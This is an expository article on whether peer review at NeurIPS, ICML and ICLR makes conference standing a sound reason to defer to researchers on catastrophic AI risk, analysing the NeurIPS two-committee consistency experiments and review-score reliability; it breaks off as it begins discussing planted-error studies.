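# Reliability of machine learning conference peer review as a check on claims

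## How the conferences review papers, and the argument that rests on it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, and nearly all current artificial intelligence depends on it. Its researchers publish mainly at three yearly conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The conferences choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read each submission and advise on whether to accept it, and most submissions are rejected. Researchers whose papers are accepted repeatedly gain conference standing, a reputation widely treated as a mark of expertise both inside and outside the field.

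People also use the reputation researchers earn from conference papers to judge their views on catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes deaths or a loss of human control on the scale of a civilisation. Most of the papers don't address this risk. Some researchers with long publication records think the danger is urgent, and others with equally long records dismiss it. Whether those records are a reason to believe either group depends on what conference review tests, and therefore on how the reviewing works.

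### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, researchers use conferences to discuss work that they will later publish in a journal. Computer science conferences are instead a terminal venue, meaning the final place a piece of work is published, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reviewers use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). Reviewers at many of these conferences read the full paper rather than only an abstract, and researchers often rank the conferences level with journals or above them.

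The field also has journals, and ICLR counts a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* towards qualifying as a reviewer, just as it counts one at NeurIPS. But a journal editor can ask for several rounds of revision with no fixed end, while a conference decides once, by a date announced in advance. ICML took full papers until 28 January 2026 and scheduled its decisions for 30 April. An author whose paper is rejected can submit it elsewhere almost at once, because the conferences stagger their calendars. ICML, for example, set its January deadline to fall after ICLR had announced its decisions.

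### From submission to decision

Suppose a group submits a paper to ICML in January 2026. It goes to the main track, which takes research results (a much smaller position track, with its own reviewers, takes argued viewpoints). The authors remove their names from the paper. Normally they must also nominate a qualified person to review other people's submissions. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues justify this rule in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as a way of giving back for having one's own work reviewed.

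The organisers desk-reject submissions that break rules, such as those on length or anonymity, without judging their merit. Desk rejection accounts for few of the submissions that drop out. ICLR (2026) desk-rejected 779 of the 19,525 valid submissions to its 2026 conference. Authors withdrew another 5,042, and a little over 13,700 papers went on to a decision.

The organisers then match papers to reviewers. Reviewers bid on the submissions they would like to read, software scores how well each paper fits each reviewer's expertise, and the organisers exclude people with a conflict of interest. At NeurIPS, this includes anyone who has written a research article with one of the paper's authors in the last three years.

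Reviewers need only modest qualifications. ICML requires the research experience of a second-year graduate student and at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. It aimed to give each reviewer five or six submissions, and the reviewing period lasted four weeks. Reviewers had to read the whole body of each paper, but not necessarily the appendices. ICLR reviewers don't have to read the appendices either. ICLR limits the main text to nine pages, sets no limit on appendices, and suggests putting the complete proof of a theorem in the appendix, so a reviewer can follow all the instructions without reading the complete proof.

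Each paper also has an area chair, a more senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICML asks that area chairs be at least assistant professors or the equivalent in industry. A paper's reviewers and area chair make up its committee. Kim and colleagues counted 17,886 reviewers and 1,728 area chairs for 24,661 submissions at ICML 2026, or about fourteen submissions per area chair. The conference accepted 26.6% of submissions.

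Authors respond after the reviews are in. At ICML, the exchange has three rounds, each limited to 5,000 characters: the authors' rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up, and the authors' reply. Some reviewers never respond. ICML has told area chairs to treat silence as a sign that the reviewer did not read the rebuttal, and to consider giving that review less weight.

At NeurIPS, the area chair writes a first meta-review, a short judgement on the whole paper, before the authors respond. For borderline papers, it lists the issues the authors would have to resolve, and the area chair should be ready to accept the paper if they resolve all of them. Authors may report new results in their response but may not submit a revised paper, and the committee judges the original. ICLR lets authors revise their papers until the public discussion closes, though reviewers may ignore revisions that differ greatly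 from the version they first read.

The committee then discusses the paper in private, without the authors. The area chair must base the recommendation on the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment. ICLR stresses that scores are not the only measure. At NeurIPS, area chairs rarely overrule unanimous reviewers, and any who want to must justify it as thoroughly as in a full review. Senior area chairs, who each oversee about ten area chairs at NeurIPS, compare recommendations so that one group does not judge more harshly than another. The program chairs, who run the whole process, discuss the proposed decisions with the senior area chairs before they become final.

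### What stays hidden and what becomes public

All three conferences review double-blind, meaning that reviewers do not see who wrote a paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. However, authors may post the same paper online under their own names during the review. The conferences forbid reviewers to search for it, but ICML concedes that it cannot enforce the ban and that a reviewer may already have seen the named version legitimately. If reviewers recognise a famous group's work and favour it, the group's publication record partly reflects its reputation, yet people later cite that record as proof that the reputation is deserved. At ICLR 2026, the blinding failed completely for some papers when somebody circulated the names of authors and reviewers, and ICLR banned that person.

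After the decision, NeurIPS publishes the reviews, the meta-reviews and the discussion with the authors for every accepted paper, without the reviewers' names. If a paper is rejected, its authors can choose to make these public too. ICML began publishing reviews on the same terms in 2025. ICLR is far more open. It puts the anonymous reviews online while the discussion continues, and anyone with an account can comment under their own name. Afterwards it reveals who wrote every submission, including the rejected and withdrawn ones. The chairs argue in ICLR's submission policies that people who ask others to spend time on a paper should be willing to put their names to it, whatever the outcome.

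Most of what NeurIPS and ICML release concerns accepted papers, so outsiders who want to know why reviewers reject papers have to rely mainly on ICLR.

### What reviewers put on the form

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reproduce the complete review form from NeurIPS 2021, where they were program chairs. Reviewers summarised the paper and assessed its originality, quality, clarity and significance in free text. Further fields covered limitations, harm to society, ethical concerns and the hours spent on the review. An overall rating ran from 10, for a seminal paper among the top 5% of those accepted, to 1, for a paper that is "trivial or wrong". The lowest grade oddly groups triviality with error, although a paper can have either fault without the other.

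Reviewers also had to grade their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the wording of the grades is unusually frank.

| Grade | How sure the reviewer is | Whether the reviewer checked the mathematics and other details |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain, and very familiar with related work | Checked carefully |
| 4 | Confident but not certain; a misunderstanding is unlikely | The wording leaves this open |
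| 3 | Fairly confident; may have misunderstood some parts | Not checked carefully |
| 2 | Willing to defend the assessment, but quite likely missed central parts | Not checked carefully |
| 1 | An educated guess | Not checked carefully |

Only reviewers who give the top confidence grade state that they checked the mathematics. NeurIPS and ICML both kept the scale in 2026, almost word for word. In the ICML reviews that Kim and colleagues compared, mean confidence was between 3.5 and 3.6. That is about halfway between a 3, with which a reviewer admits that the details went unchecked, and a 4, which leaves the question open. These averages need to be read with caution, because a 3 on a paper with hardly any mathematics is less of an admission than it seems, and NeurIPS warns its area chairs that the score may reflect a reviewer's personality more than anything else. Still, the conferences clearly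 do not expect every reviewer to verify every result, and they count the reviews of those who have not.

NeurIPS still judges papers on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Reviewers score each from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 6. Authors now also pick a contribution type, such as theory or negative results. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each (NeurIPS, 2026). In the general interpretation, quality covers whether the paper is technically sound and whether theory or experiment supports its claims well. For theory papers, correctness comes first. Reviewers are "not expected to verify every line", but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to have high confidence in the results.

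Only one of the four review criteria, soundness, concerns whether a paper's claims are true. The other three concern whether readers can follow the paper, whether it matters to the community and whether it is new. ICML tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, because a modest paper can be rigorous and an exciting one must still meet the same technical standard. Reviewers at these conferences judge even soundness by reading the paper. They may run the code if the authors supply it, but they don't have to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) distinguishes peer review, which screens for competent methods, originality and significance, from replication, which tests whether a result holds up in a different laboratory under slightly different conditions.

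### The argument from standing

People who cite a researcher's publication record in a debate about AI risk seldom explain why the record should count. Stated in full, their argument needs five premises.

Premise 1 (consistency): Whether a paper gets in depends more on the paper than on who reviews it.

Premise 2 (accuracy): Reviewers catch false and unsupported claims.

Premise 3 (scope): The claims that reviewers examine include claims that bear on catastrophic AI risk.

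Premise 4 (uptake): Criticism changes papers, later research and what the field believes.

Premise 5 (from papers to judgement): A record of accepted papers is evidence about how well a person judges risk.

Conclusion: Conference standing is a reason to defer to a researcher on catastrophic AI risk.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and the argument can succeed even if none of them holds perfectly. But the premises support it in different ways, so strength in one will not always make up for weakness in another.

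Either of the first two premises could be true without the other. Two committees might agree about every paper because they share the same mistaken belief, which would make review consistent but inaccurate. Reviewers might also reject every false paper but disagree, as a matter of taste, about which of the sound ones to accept. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers at NeurIPS would have changed if a second committee had decided, as in a similar experiment in 2014. This result bears directly on premise 1 but only indirectly on premise 2. Luck in single decisions also matters less over a long record, because it tends to average out over thirty papers, but shared errors do not average out however long the record is.

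Premise 3 has to connect the argument to its subject. A paper might present a faster way to train a model, prove that the method converges, and open with a sentence about the promise or the danger of advanced AI. Reviewers may have checked the proof carefully, but they would have accepted the opening sentence whether it mentioned promise or danger, so acceptance doesn't support it. If most papers are like this, a researcher can have an excellent record even though no reviewer has ever tested their beliefs about catastrophe. The argument then rests entirely on premise 5, the more ambitious claim that skill at producing one kind of paper carries over to the very different task of forecasting.

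The argument supports an alarmed researcher and a dismissive one equally, so it doesn't help a reader choose between two people of similar standing who disagree.

A related dispute concerns work that has not been through review at all. Much writing on catastrophic AI risk first appeared on blogs and internet forums, a good deal of it from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some academic critics of the movement hold that claims this strong should pass anonymous review by specialists before anyone puts much confidence in them. Readers mostly cannot check such work for themselves, they argue, and comments under a post are no substitute, because they arrive after publication and cannot stop it. They also point to grant agencies and economics journals, where work that referees rated highly goes on to collect more citations. (Citations measure attention,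 which is a different thing from being right.)

Others deny that review is the right test. They argue that publication does not establish truth, that reviewers usually do not check the mathematics, that seniority sways decisions, and that who wrote a piece predicts its quality better than where it appeared. Some of them grant that the typical reviewed paper is still better than the typical forum post. That seems right, but it barely weakens their position, because review can raise the average quality of papers without testing the particular claims at issue. The two sides disagree about premises 2 and 3.

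### Longino's four conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino offers a way to ask the question about a whole community instead of a single filter. She starts from the premise that data alone never determine which theory is correct. Researchers close the gap with background assumptions, which mostly go unstated, and criticism from other people exposes them. Only some kinds of criticism do this, and in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino listed four features that a community needs before its consensus can qualify as knowledge.

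- There must be recognised public venues for criticism of evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. This touches premises 2 and 3, since conference review is such a venue only for the claims that reviewers actually examine.
- There must be uptake. It is not enough to tolerate dissent; the community's beliefs have to change over time in response to it. This is premise 4.
- There must be public standards, to which critics can appeal and which are themselves open to criticism. This touches premise 1, because committees that share no standard have little reason to reach the same decision.
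- There must be equality of intellectual authority, so that consensus comes out of critical dialogue and not from power or the exclusion of dissenters. This touches premise 5, which grants some people more authority than others.

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino calls the fourth condition "tempered equality of intellectual authority". She never held that everyone deserves an equal say on every matter regardless of training or past record. A defender of premise 5 can therefore accept her condition and reply that a publication record is one of the things that should temper equality. That reply works for questions on which the record was earned, but the dispute is over whether catastrophic AI risk is one of them.

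On paper, the three conferences meet some of these conditions fairly well. They publish their criteria, double-blind review keeps rank out of the judgement where anonymity holds, and ICLR opens its discussions to outsiders. But Longino warns that assumptions shared by every member of a community will escape criticism, and may even grow stronger because they appear to have survived it. Her remedy is criticism from other communities, whereas people qualify to review for these conferences by having published at them or at similar venues. If machine learning researchers share a blind spot about the dangers of their work, or a tendency to exaggerate them, reviewers drawn from the same group are poorly placed to notice.

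The argument from standing has a further gap, which would remain even at a conference that satisfied all four of Longino's conditions. Longino describes when a community's consensus deserves trust, and a claim earns that trust by surviving public criticism. A researcher's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe has not been through that process merely because the researcher's papers have.

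## Whether two committees reach the same decision

Premise 1, that a paper's acceptance depends more on the paper than on its reviewers, is the easiest of the five to test. A conference can assign the same papers to two independent committees and compare their decisions, as NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021.

### The two experiments

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the experiment they ran as program chairs in 2014. They drew 170 papers at random from 1,678 submissions. They split the reviewers into two committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had experts in every area. Authors knew their paper was in the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. The conference took any paper that either committee accepted. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

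The two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Before seeing the results, Cortes and Lawrence, the chairs, had guessed 25% and 20%, and the median guess on a public forecasting site was around 30%.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. They duplicated a random 10% of the papers, recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and divided these people at random between the two copies. A different senior area chair oversaw each copy. The 2014 experiment had divided the whole reviewing body once, rather than separately for each paper. Its area chairs also knew which papers were duplicates, and Cortes and Lawrence cannot rule out that the chairs treated those papers a little generously. In 2021 the organisers told nobody on the committees which papers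 were duplicates.

| Outcome | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 (13.3%) | 99 (11.2%) |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 (60.8%) | 580 (65.8%) |
| Papers | 166 | 882 |

The disagreement rate is the middle row. (The 2021 report in one place gives the size of the earlier sample as 116. That is a misprint for 166.)

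The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement. That is reasonable, since authors tend to withdraw when the reviews are bad, but neither committee decided on those papers. Without them, the disagreement rate is 203 out of 764, or 26.6%.

Authors caused another problem in 2021. The chairs had asked them to answer each set of reviews independently, but some put nearly all their effort into the copy that looked more likely to succeed, and a few said so openly. For 50 papers, the authors commented only on the copy with the higher average score. This could create disagreement between the committees, because the neglected copy lost whatever chance a good reply would have given it. Complete silence can explain hardly any of the 203 split decisions, though, since only two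 of those 50 papers were accepted. Half-hearted replies are harder to count, but they may be one reason the committees accepted an average of only 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the papers outside the experiment.

### What a lottery would have produced

Two committees that each reject most papers will agree on many of them no matter how they choose, so a disagreement rate of 23% means little unless it is compared with the rate expected by chance.

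Suppose each committee accepts a share p of the papers by drawing lots. The chance that the first accepts a given paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p). The chance of the opposite split is the same, so the random baseline for disagreement is 2p(1 − p).

In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 of the 882 papers, an average acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees accepting papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of them, or about 310. The real committees disagreed on 203, about 35% fewer. For 2014, Beygelzimer and colleagues put the random baseline at 37.5% and the reduction at 31%.

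The disagreement rate is higher when measured as a share of acceptances. In 2021 the two committees issued 401 acceptances in total, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper, a flip rate of 50.6%. In 2014 it was 43 out of 87, or 49.4%. A lottery with the 2021 acceptance rate p would have given a flip rate of 1 − p, or 77.3%, so the improvement over chance is again 35%. Rejections were much more stable. A paper that one committee rejected in 2021 had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 17.5% in 2014.

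People who followed the 2014 experiment at the time often remember a higher flip rate, nearer 60%. They knew that the committees had split on 43 papers, but not how many each had accepted. Eric Price, a theoretical computer scientist who wrote about the result within days, assumed that each committee had accepted 22.5% of its papers, like the conference as a whole. That would be 37 or 38 papers, and 21 out of 37 is 57%. John Langford (2015), in *The NIPS experiment* (NeurIPS was called NIPS until 2018), rounded the figure to about 60%. The committees had actually accepted 43 and 44 papers, so the estimate was too high because its denominator was too small. Lawrence notes in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* that the higher acceptance rate among the duplicates is well within sampling error.

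The 2014 experiment included so few accepted papers that its exact figures are imprecise. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers. The 2021 sample was five times as large and showed nearly the same rate of disagreement between committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues see no sign that decisions became more arbitrary between the two experiments, but the 2014 experiment was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

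### The papers at the top

Two committees might agree more often about outstanding papers than about middling ones. NeurIPS gives talks to the accepted papers it considers best. In 2021, it gave 55 of its 2,334 accepted papers a talk, called an oral, and another 260 a shorter talk, called a spotlight. The rest appeared only as posters.

Among the 882 duplicated papers, one committee chose 29 for an oral or a spotlight and the other chose 25. Three papers were on both lists. Choosing at random would have produced an overlap of about one paper (29 × 25 / 882 ≈ 0.8).

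Papers that one committee rated among the best at the conference, choosing them for an oral or a spotlight, were hardly more likely to be accepted by the other committee than papers chosen for a poster. In the full table of outcomes, the other committee rejected 26 of the 54 oral and spotlight choices (48%), compared with 51% of the poster choices. The other committee accepted all six orals as posters, but six papers are too few to support a conclusion.

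Area chairs had also noted which decisions they would not mind seeing moved up or down. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to estimate how often two committees would have agreed if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Improvement over chance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 8% | 88.8% |
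| All but the posters that chairs would let go | 16.0% | 20.3% | 25% | 63.2% |
| The actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35% | 50.6% |
| Also the rejections that chairs would let in | 34.4% | 29.4% | 35% | 42.7% |

(The 2021 report prints 5.8% for the disagreement rate in the top row. Its own counts give 48 papers out of 882, or 5.4%, and only that figure fits the 8% improvement.)

The disagreement rate falls as the conference becomes stricter, but this is not an improvement relative to chance. Lawrence explains that a selective conference will always have a high flip rate because, when few papers deserve a place and many do not, even a small rate of mistaken acceptances fills a large part of the programme. He adds that paper quality is a continuum, and the cutoff for acceptance often falls where papers are most concentrated. Committees have a further reason to disagree about orals and spotlights,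 because chairs pick them partly for their appeal to a broad audience. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that judging this appeal is more a matter of taste than scoring a paper.

On these numbers, a spotlight is only slightly stronger evidence than a poster of what a second committee would have thought of the paper, even though spotlights are rarer and people read one on a researcher's record as a stronger sign of merit.

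### What more reviewers would achieve

Decisions are coarse, so both experiments also compared scores. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that one committee's average predicts the other's perfectly. The 2021 correlation was already 0.575 before the authors replied to the reviews, so weeks of rebuttal and discussion barely brought the committees closer together.

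An obvious remedy is to give each paper more reviewers, because individual quirks partly cancel out in an average. A formula from psychological testing, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, tells how much this helps. If r is the correlation between two single reviewers and R the correlation between the averages of two panels with k reviewers each, then

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

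The formula requires the number of reviewers per paper, and Beygelzimer and colleagues do not give the usual number. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, counted the reviews in a public copy of the NeurIPS 2021 data and found that four was typical. Solving the formula for r, with R at 0.586 and k at 4, gives 0.586 / (4 − 3 × 0.586), or about 0.26. With only three reviewers, r would be 0.32, so in either case two reviewers of the same paper agree only loosely.

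Reviewers in other fields also often disagree. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 journal manuscripts and found an average reliability of 0.34 between referees.

Starting from 0.26, the formula gives the following returns.

| Reviewers per paper | Correlation between two panels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
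| 8 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.81 |
| 26 | 0.90 |

The effect of doubling the number of reviewers per paper on decisions depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top 22.7%, a correlation of 0.586 between the two committees' scores gives a flip rate of about 49%, close to the observed rate. Doubling the reviewers would raise the correlation to 0.74 and lower the flip rate to roughly 39%, so the outcome for about one in ten accepted papers would no longer depend on which committee reviewed it. This would require much more reviewing work, as NeurIPS already had 20,518 reviewers in 2025.

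Even this modest gain depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the added reviewers are as good as the existing ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of a child's aggressiveness that only the parents can rate, where it is futile to calculate what more parents would add. The problem is similar but less severe for peer review, since more reviewers can be found. The 2025 program chairs wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) that recruiting at a larger scale makes it likelier that inexperienced people handle a paper. The formula also assumes that reviewers err independently, but committee members read one another's reviews and discuss them.

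### How much of a score is opinion

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a score comes from the reviewer. They modelled each score in 2014 as the sum of the quality that everybody sees in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Across some 6,000 scores, they estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for particular opinion. After correcting for harshness, about half the variance in scores was subjective, meaning it came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share.

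They regard the estimate that half of the variation in a single score is shared between reviewers as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees. This comparison overstates how much reviewers agree, because 0.55 is a correlation between averages of about three scores, while the estimate of one half is for single scores. If half of the variation in single scores were shared, averages of three should correlate at 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula. By the same formula, a correlation of 0.55 implies that only 29% of the variation in a single score is shared.

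Discussion probably accounts for some of the gap. When a committee's reviewers move closer together through discussion, a model that estimates a paper's quality from what they agree on will count their compromise as quality. A second committee will have a different discussion and will not reach the same compromise. Huang identifies this effect as a likely bias in a similar model.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half the variance in review scores is subjective. Their simulation based on that estimate, with three reviewers per paper, predicted that a second committee would accept a little over 60% of the papers the first had accepted. In the experiment, the figure was about half. They could attribute the difference to the small sample, but when Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more papers, the figure was again about half. The estimate therefore looks too low.

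Cortes and Lawrence do not think a conference should try to eliminate this subjective part, because some criteria, such as novelty, are matters of opinion. Two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references, but that would be a bad way to choose papers. Cortes and Lawrence also argue that it is better for reviewers to make different mistakes than the same one, because a shared mistake would lead them to wrongly reject the same kind of paper every year.

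### Luck, or borderline cases

Commentators disagree about what the experiments show. Price and Langford took the 2014 result to mean that acceptance is largely a matter of luck. Price suggested, as a rule of thumb, that committees reliably reject half the submissions and toss a coin for each of the others. Both committees would then accept 12.5% of the papers, split on 25%, and both reject 62.5%. The observed figures were 13.3%, 25.9% and 60.8%. The 2021 results fit almost as well if committees tossed a coin for 46% of the papers and rejected the rest.

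The close fit does not establish the coin-flip model, because the bell-curve calculation above also gives a flip rate of about one half. In that calculation, every paper has a definite quality, and better papers have a better chance of acceptance. Price himself listed other possibilities, such as a small group of clear acceptances, a larger group of clear rejections, and a "messy middle" between them. The models differ in whether they include a core of excellent papers that any competent committee would accept. Counts of acceptances and rejections cannot show whether such a core exists, though the poor agreement over spotlights suggests that any core is small.

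Most splits may involve papers that could reasonably have gone either way, and Beygelzimer and colleagues provide two pieces of evidence for this. They recounted the splits, treating two decisions as agreement if, for example, one committee rejected a paper and the other accepted it as a poster but would not have minded its rejection. The disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement.

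Neither piece of evidence gives the reassuring view much support. Even under the lenient count, the committees split on about 141 papers (16.0%), which is more than two thirds of the original splits and equal to about 35% of all acceptances. Committees that drew lots would also split less often under the lenient count, so the 16.0% needs to be compared with a random baseline counted the same way, which the 2021 report does not supply.

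In the survey, chairs responded about 99 of the 203 split papers, and both committees replied for only 18 of those. The chair stood by the original decision in 45% of the responses and thought the other committee had been right in 7%. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or a close predecessor that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, which is hard to attribute to hesitation over a borderline case.

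The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because the fate of a borderline paper depends on luck and the readings concern different questions. The organisers want to know whether the programme suffers, and it does not if a committee swaps one borderline paper for another of equal merit. Someone using acceptance to judge a researcher wants to know what the acceptance indicates. A borderline acceptance looks the same on the researcher's record as a clear one, and an equally good paper that just missed does not appear at all. The splits did the conference no harm, but that makes no difference to the argument from standing.

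### Whether there is a right ranking to find

All this assumes that papers have a true order of merit, which reviewers see more or less clearly. If there is no such order, some disagreement is not due to reviewers' mistakes. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, tested the assumption on authors, who should know their own papers best. Just after the NeurIPS 2021 submission deadline, they asked every author with more than one submission to rank those papers by scientific contribution, and promised that neither co-authors nor reviewers would see the answers.

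Rastogi and colleagues found that when the conference later accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had preferred the rejected one in 34% of cases. That figure alone could reflect poor judgment by either authors or reviewers. But co-authors who had ranked the same two joint papers also disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, excluding ties.

Two people choosing at random would agree on which of two papers is better half the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which draws on reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, puts agreement between two independent reviewers at 61.0%. Two committees would agree on about 70% of pairs if their average scores followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.586. Co-authors, who had worked on both papers for months, agreed 68% of the time, which is more often than two reviewers and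 about as often as two committees would.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that it may be fundamentally hard, or impossible, to rank papers objectively. The evidence supports "hard" better than "impossible". Authors gave rankings for only 35.5% of the papers they could have ranked, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. Two papers from one group in one year are likely to be closer in merit than two drawn at random from the conference, so co-authors probably faced a harder task than reviewers usually do. The question also did not define what counts as a contribution, so a student and a supervisor could agree on every fact about two papers and still rank them differently because one gives more weight to a new idea and the other to a thorough experiment.

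A later study, *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2026), found that authors' rankings of their own submissions to ICML 2023 helped predict citations. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors had ranked first gathered about twice as many citations as those they had ranked last, among both accepted and rejected papers. The rankings predicted citations somewhat better than the reviewers' scores did. Authors may promote their favourites, though, which could raise those papers' citations. Co-authors also disagreed about the most successful papers. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, and five were ranked last by at least one.

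Some of the disagreement between committees probably reflects real differences over what makes a paper good, which more careful reviewing would not remove. Reviewers are not at fault for these differences, but that does not make an acceptance any more informative, because readers cannot tell whose idea of a good paper prevailed.

### An estimate for ICLR

Nobody has run a two-committee experiment at ICLR, but Huang used its public reviews to estimate how often two committees would disagree. The data cover 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025. For each year, Huang fitted a statistical model that divides the variation in scores between papers and reviewers. The papers' share ranged from 38% in 2021 to 58% in 2017. Huang used a second model to estimate how scores translate into acceptance, then simulated two new committees for every paper and counted how often their decisions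 differed.

The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers when they had as many reviewers as ICLR used in each year. ICLR accepted around 40% of the papers that reached a decision in recent years, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on nearly half of them. By this estimate, ICLR beats chance by a wider margin than NeurIPS did.

That comparison is unreliable because the method underestimates disagreement in the only case where it can be checked. Huang applied it to the conditions of NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers per paper, and got a disagreement rate of 21.9%. The actual rate, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6%, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large. It could explain the smaller gap with three reviewers, where the method gave 24.0%. The simulation assumes that area chairs follow the scores mechanically. When Huang added some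 randomness to their decisions, the figure for four reviewers rose to 25.7%, which closed most of the gap.

The NeurIPS data also cannot rule out reviewers who are much less reliable than Huang's model supposes, although they do rule out much more reliable ones. When Huang set the papers' share of the variation to 70% by hand, the result was far too consistent to match the experiment. Setting it to 20%, well below the fitted value, still produced an acceptable match.

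Huang acknowledges other weaknesses. The analysis plan was written after model fitting had begun, and several important choices were made after seeing the results. The data do not identify reviewers, so the model cannot distinguish harsh reviewers from erratic ones. The scores are the final ones, which reviewers settled on after seeing each other's opinions.

Withdrawn papers are the biggest problem for any claim about change over time. Their share rose from none in the 2017 data to a quarter in 2025. Without them, disagreement in the simulation with two reviewers per paper seems to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. When Huang includes them, the rise shrinks to 0.21 points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. ICLR also went from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021, which would have offset some increase in noise. Huang finds no robust trend, but nine yearly figures are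 too few to separate these influences or to rule out a trend.

No one has directly measured how often two NeurIPS committees reach the same decision since 2021, although submissions more than doubled between 2020 and 2025. NeurIPS acknowledges that growth makes review noisier. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) announced that the conference would try to give each area chair papers from a single subject, partly to make standards more even.

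### How premise 1 fares

Taken literally, premise 1 barely holds. A correlation of 0.586 between two committees means that about 59% of the variation in a committee's average scores is common to both, and 41% is specific to that committee. Decisions are noisier than scores because they turn small differences near the acceptance threshold into a yes or a no. Even so, a paper accepted by one committee in 2021 had a 49% chance of acceptance by the other, while a rejected paper had a 15% chance. One acceptance is therefore real but weak evidence of how other reviewers would see the paper. One rejection is even weaker evidence that a paper is bad, since each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

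The argument from standing usually appeals to a researcher's whole record, which depends less on chance than a single decision does. If one researcher's submissions each had a 40% chance of acceptance and another's each had a 20% chance, the second would have at least as many acceptances as the first about 36% of the time after five submissions apiece, but only about 2% of the time after fifty. Luck can easily determine whether a young researcher's first few years go well, but it cannot by itself produce a long list of papers.

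However, a list of published papers leaves out rejected submissions. A paper with a 50% chance at each conference will get into at least one of three about 88% of the time, and a paper with a 15% chance will do so about 39% of the time. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues. Because authors can resubmit freely, the length of a publication record depends on how much a researcher writes and how persistently they submit it, as well as on how good committees think the work is.

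Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the field should put less weight on publications at leading conferences when it assesses individual researchers, especially over short periods. That seems right when comparing someone who has three papers with someone who has five. But the inconsistency of committees explains very little of the difference between someone with forty papers and someone with none, so a critic of the argument from standing will have to challenge its other premises.

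## Whether reviewers catch false claims

Suppose two committees accept every paper that reports a high enough score on a benchmark, a fixed task and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. An experiment like those at NeurIPS would find the committees perfectly consistent. Now suppose some researchers accidentally train their model on the test questions. The model scores very well, and their paper claims that the method copes with new data. Both committees would accept the paper, even though the claim may be false.

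Premise 2, that reviewers catch false and unsupported claims, therefore needs separate evidence. Researchers have gathered it by planting errors in papers before review and by searching for errors in papers that had passed review.

### Planted errors

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, ran a planted-error experiment at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. According to the slides for NeurIPS's *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025), an evening session at which Shah spoke, the team created a paper and three variants of it, each with one major error in something the paper claimed as a key contribution. All the errors were in the main text, which reviewers have to read. The program chairs collaborated on the experiment, which yielded 79 reviews.

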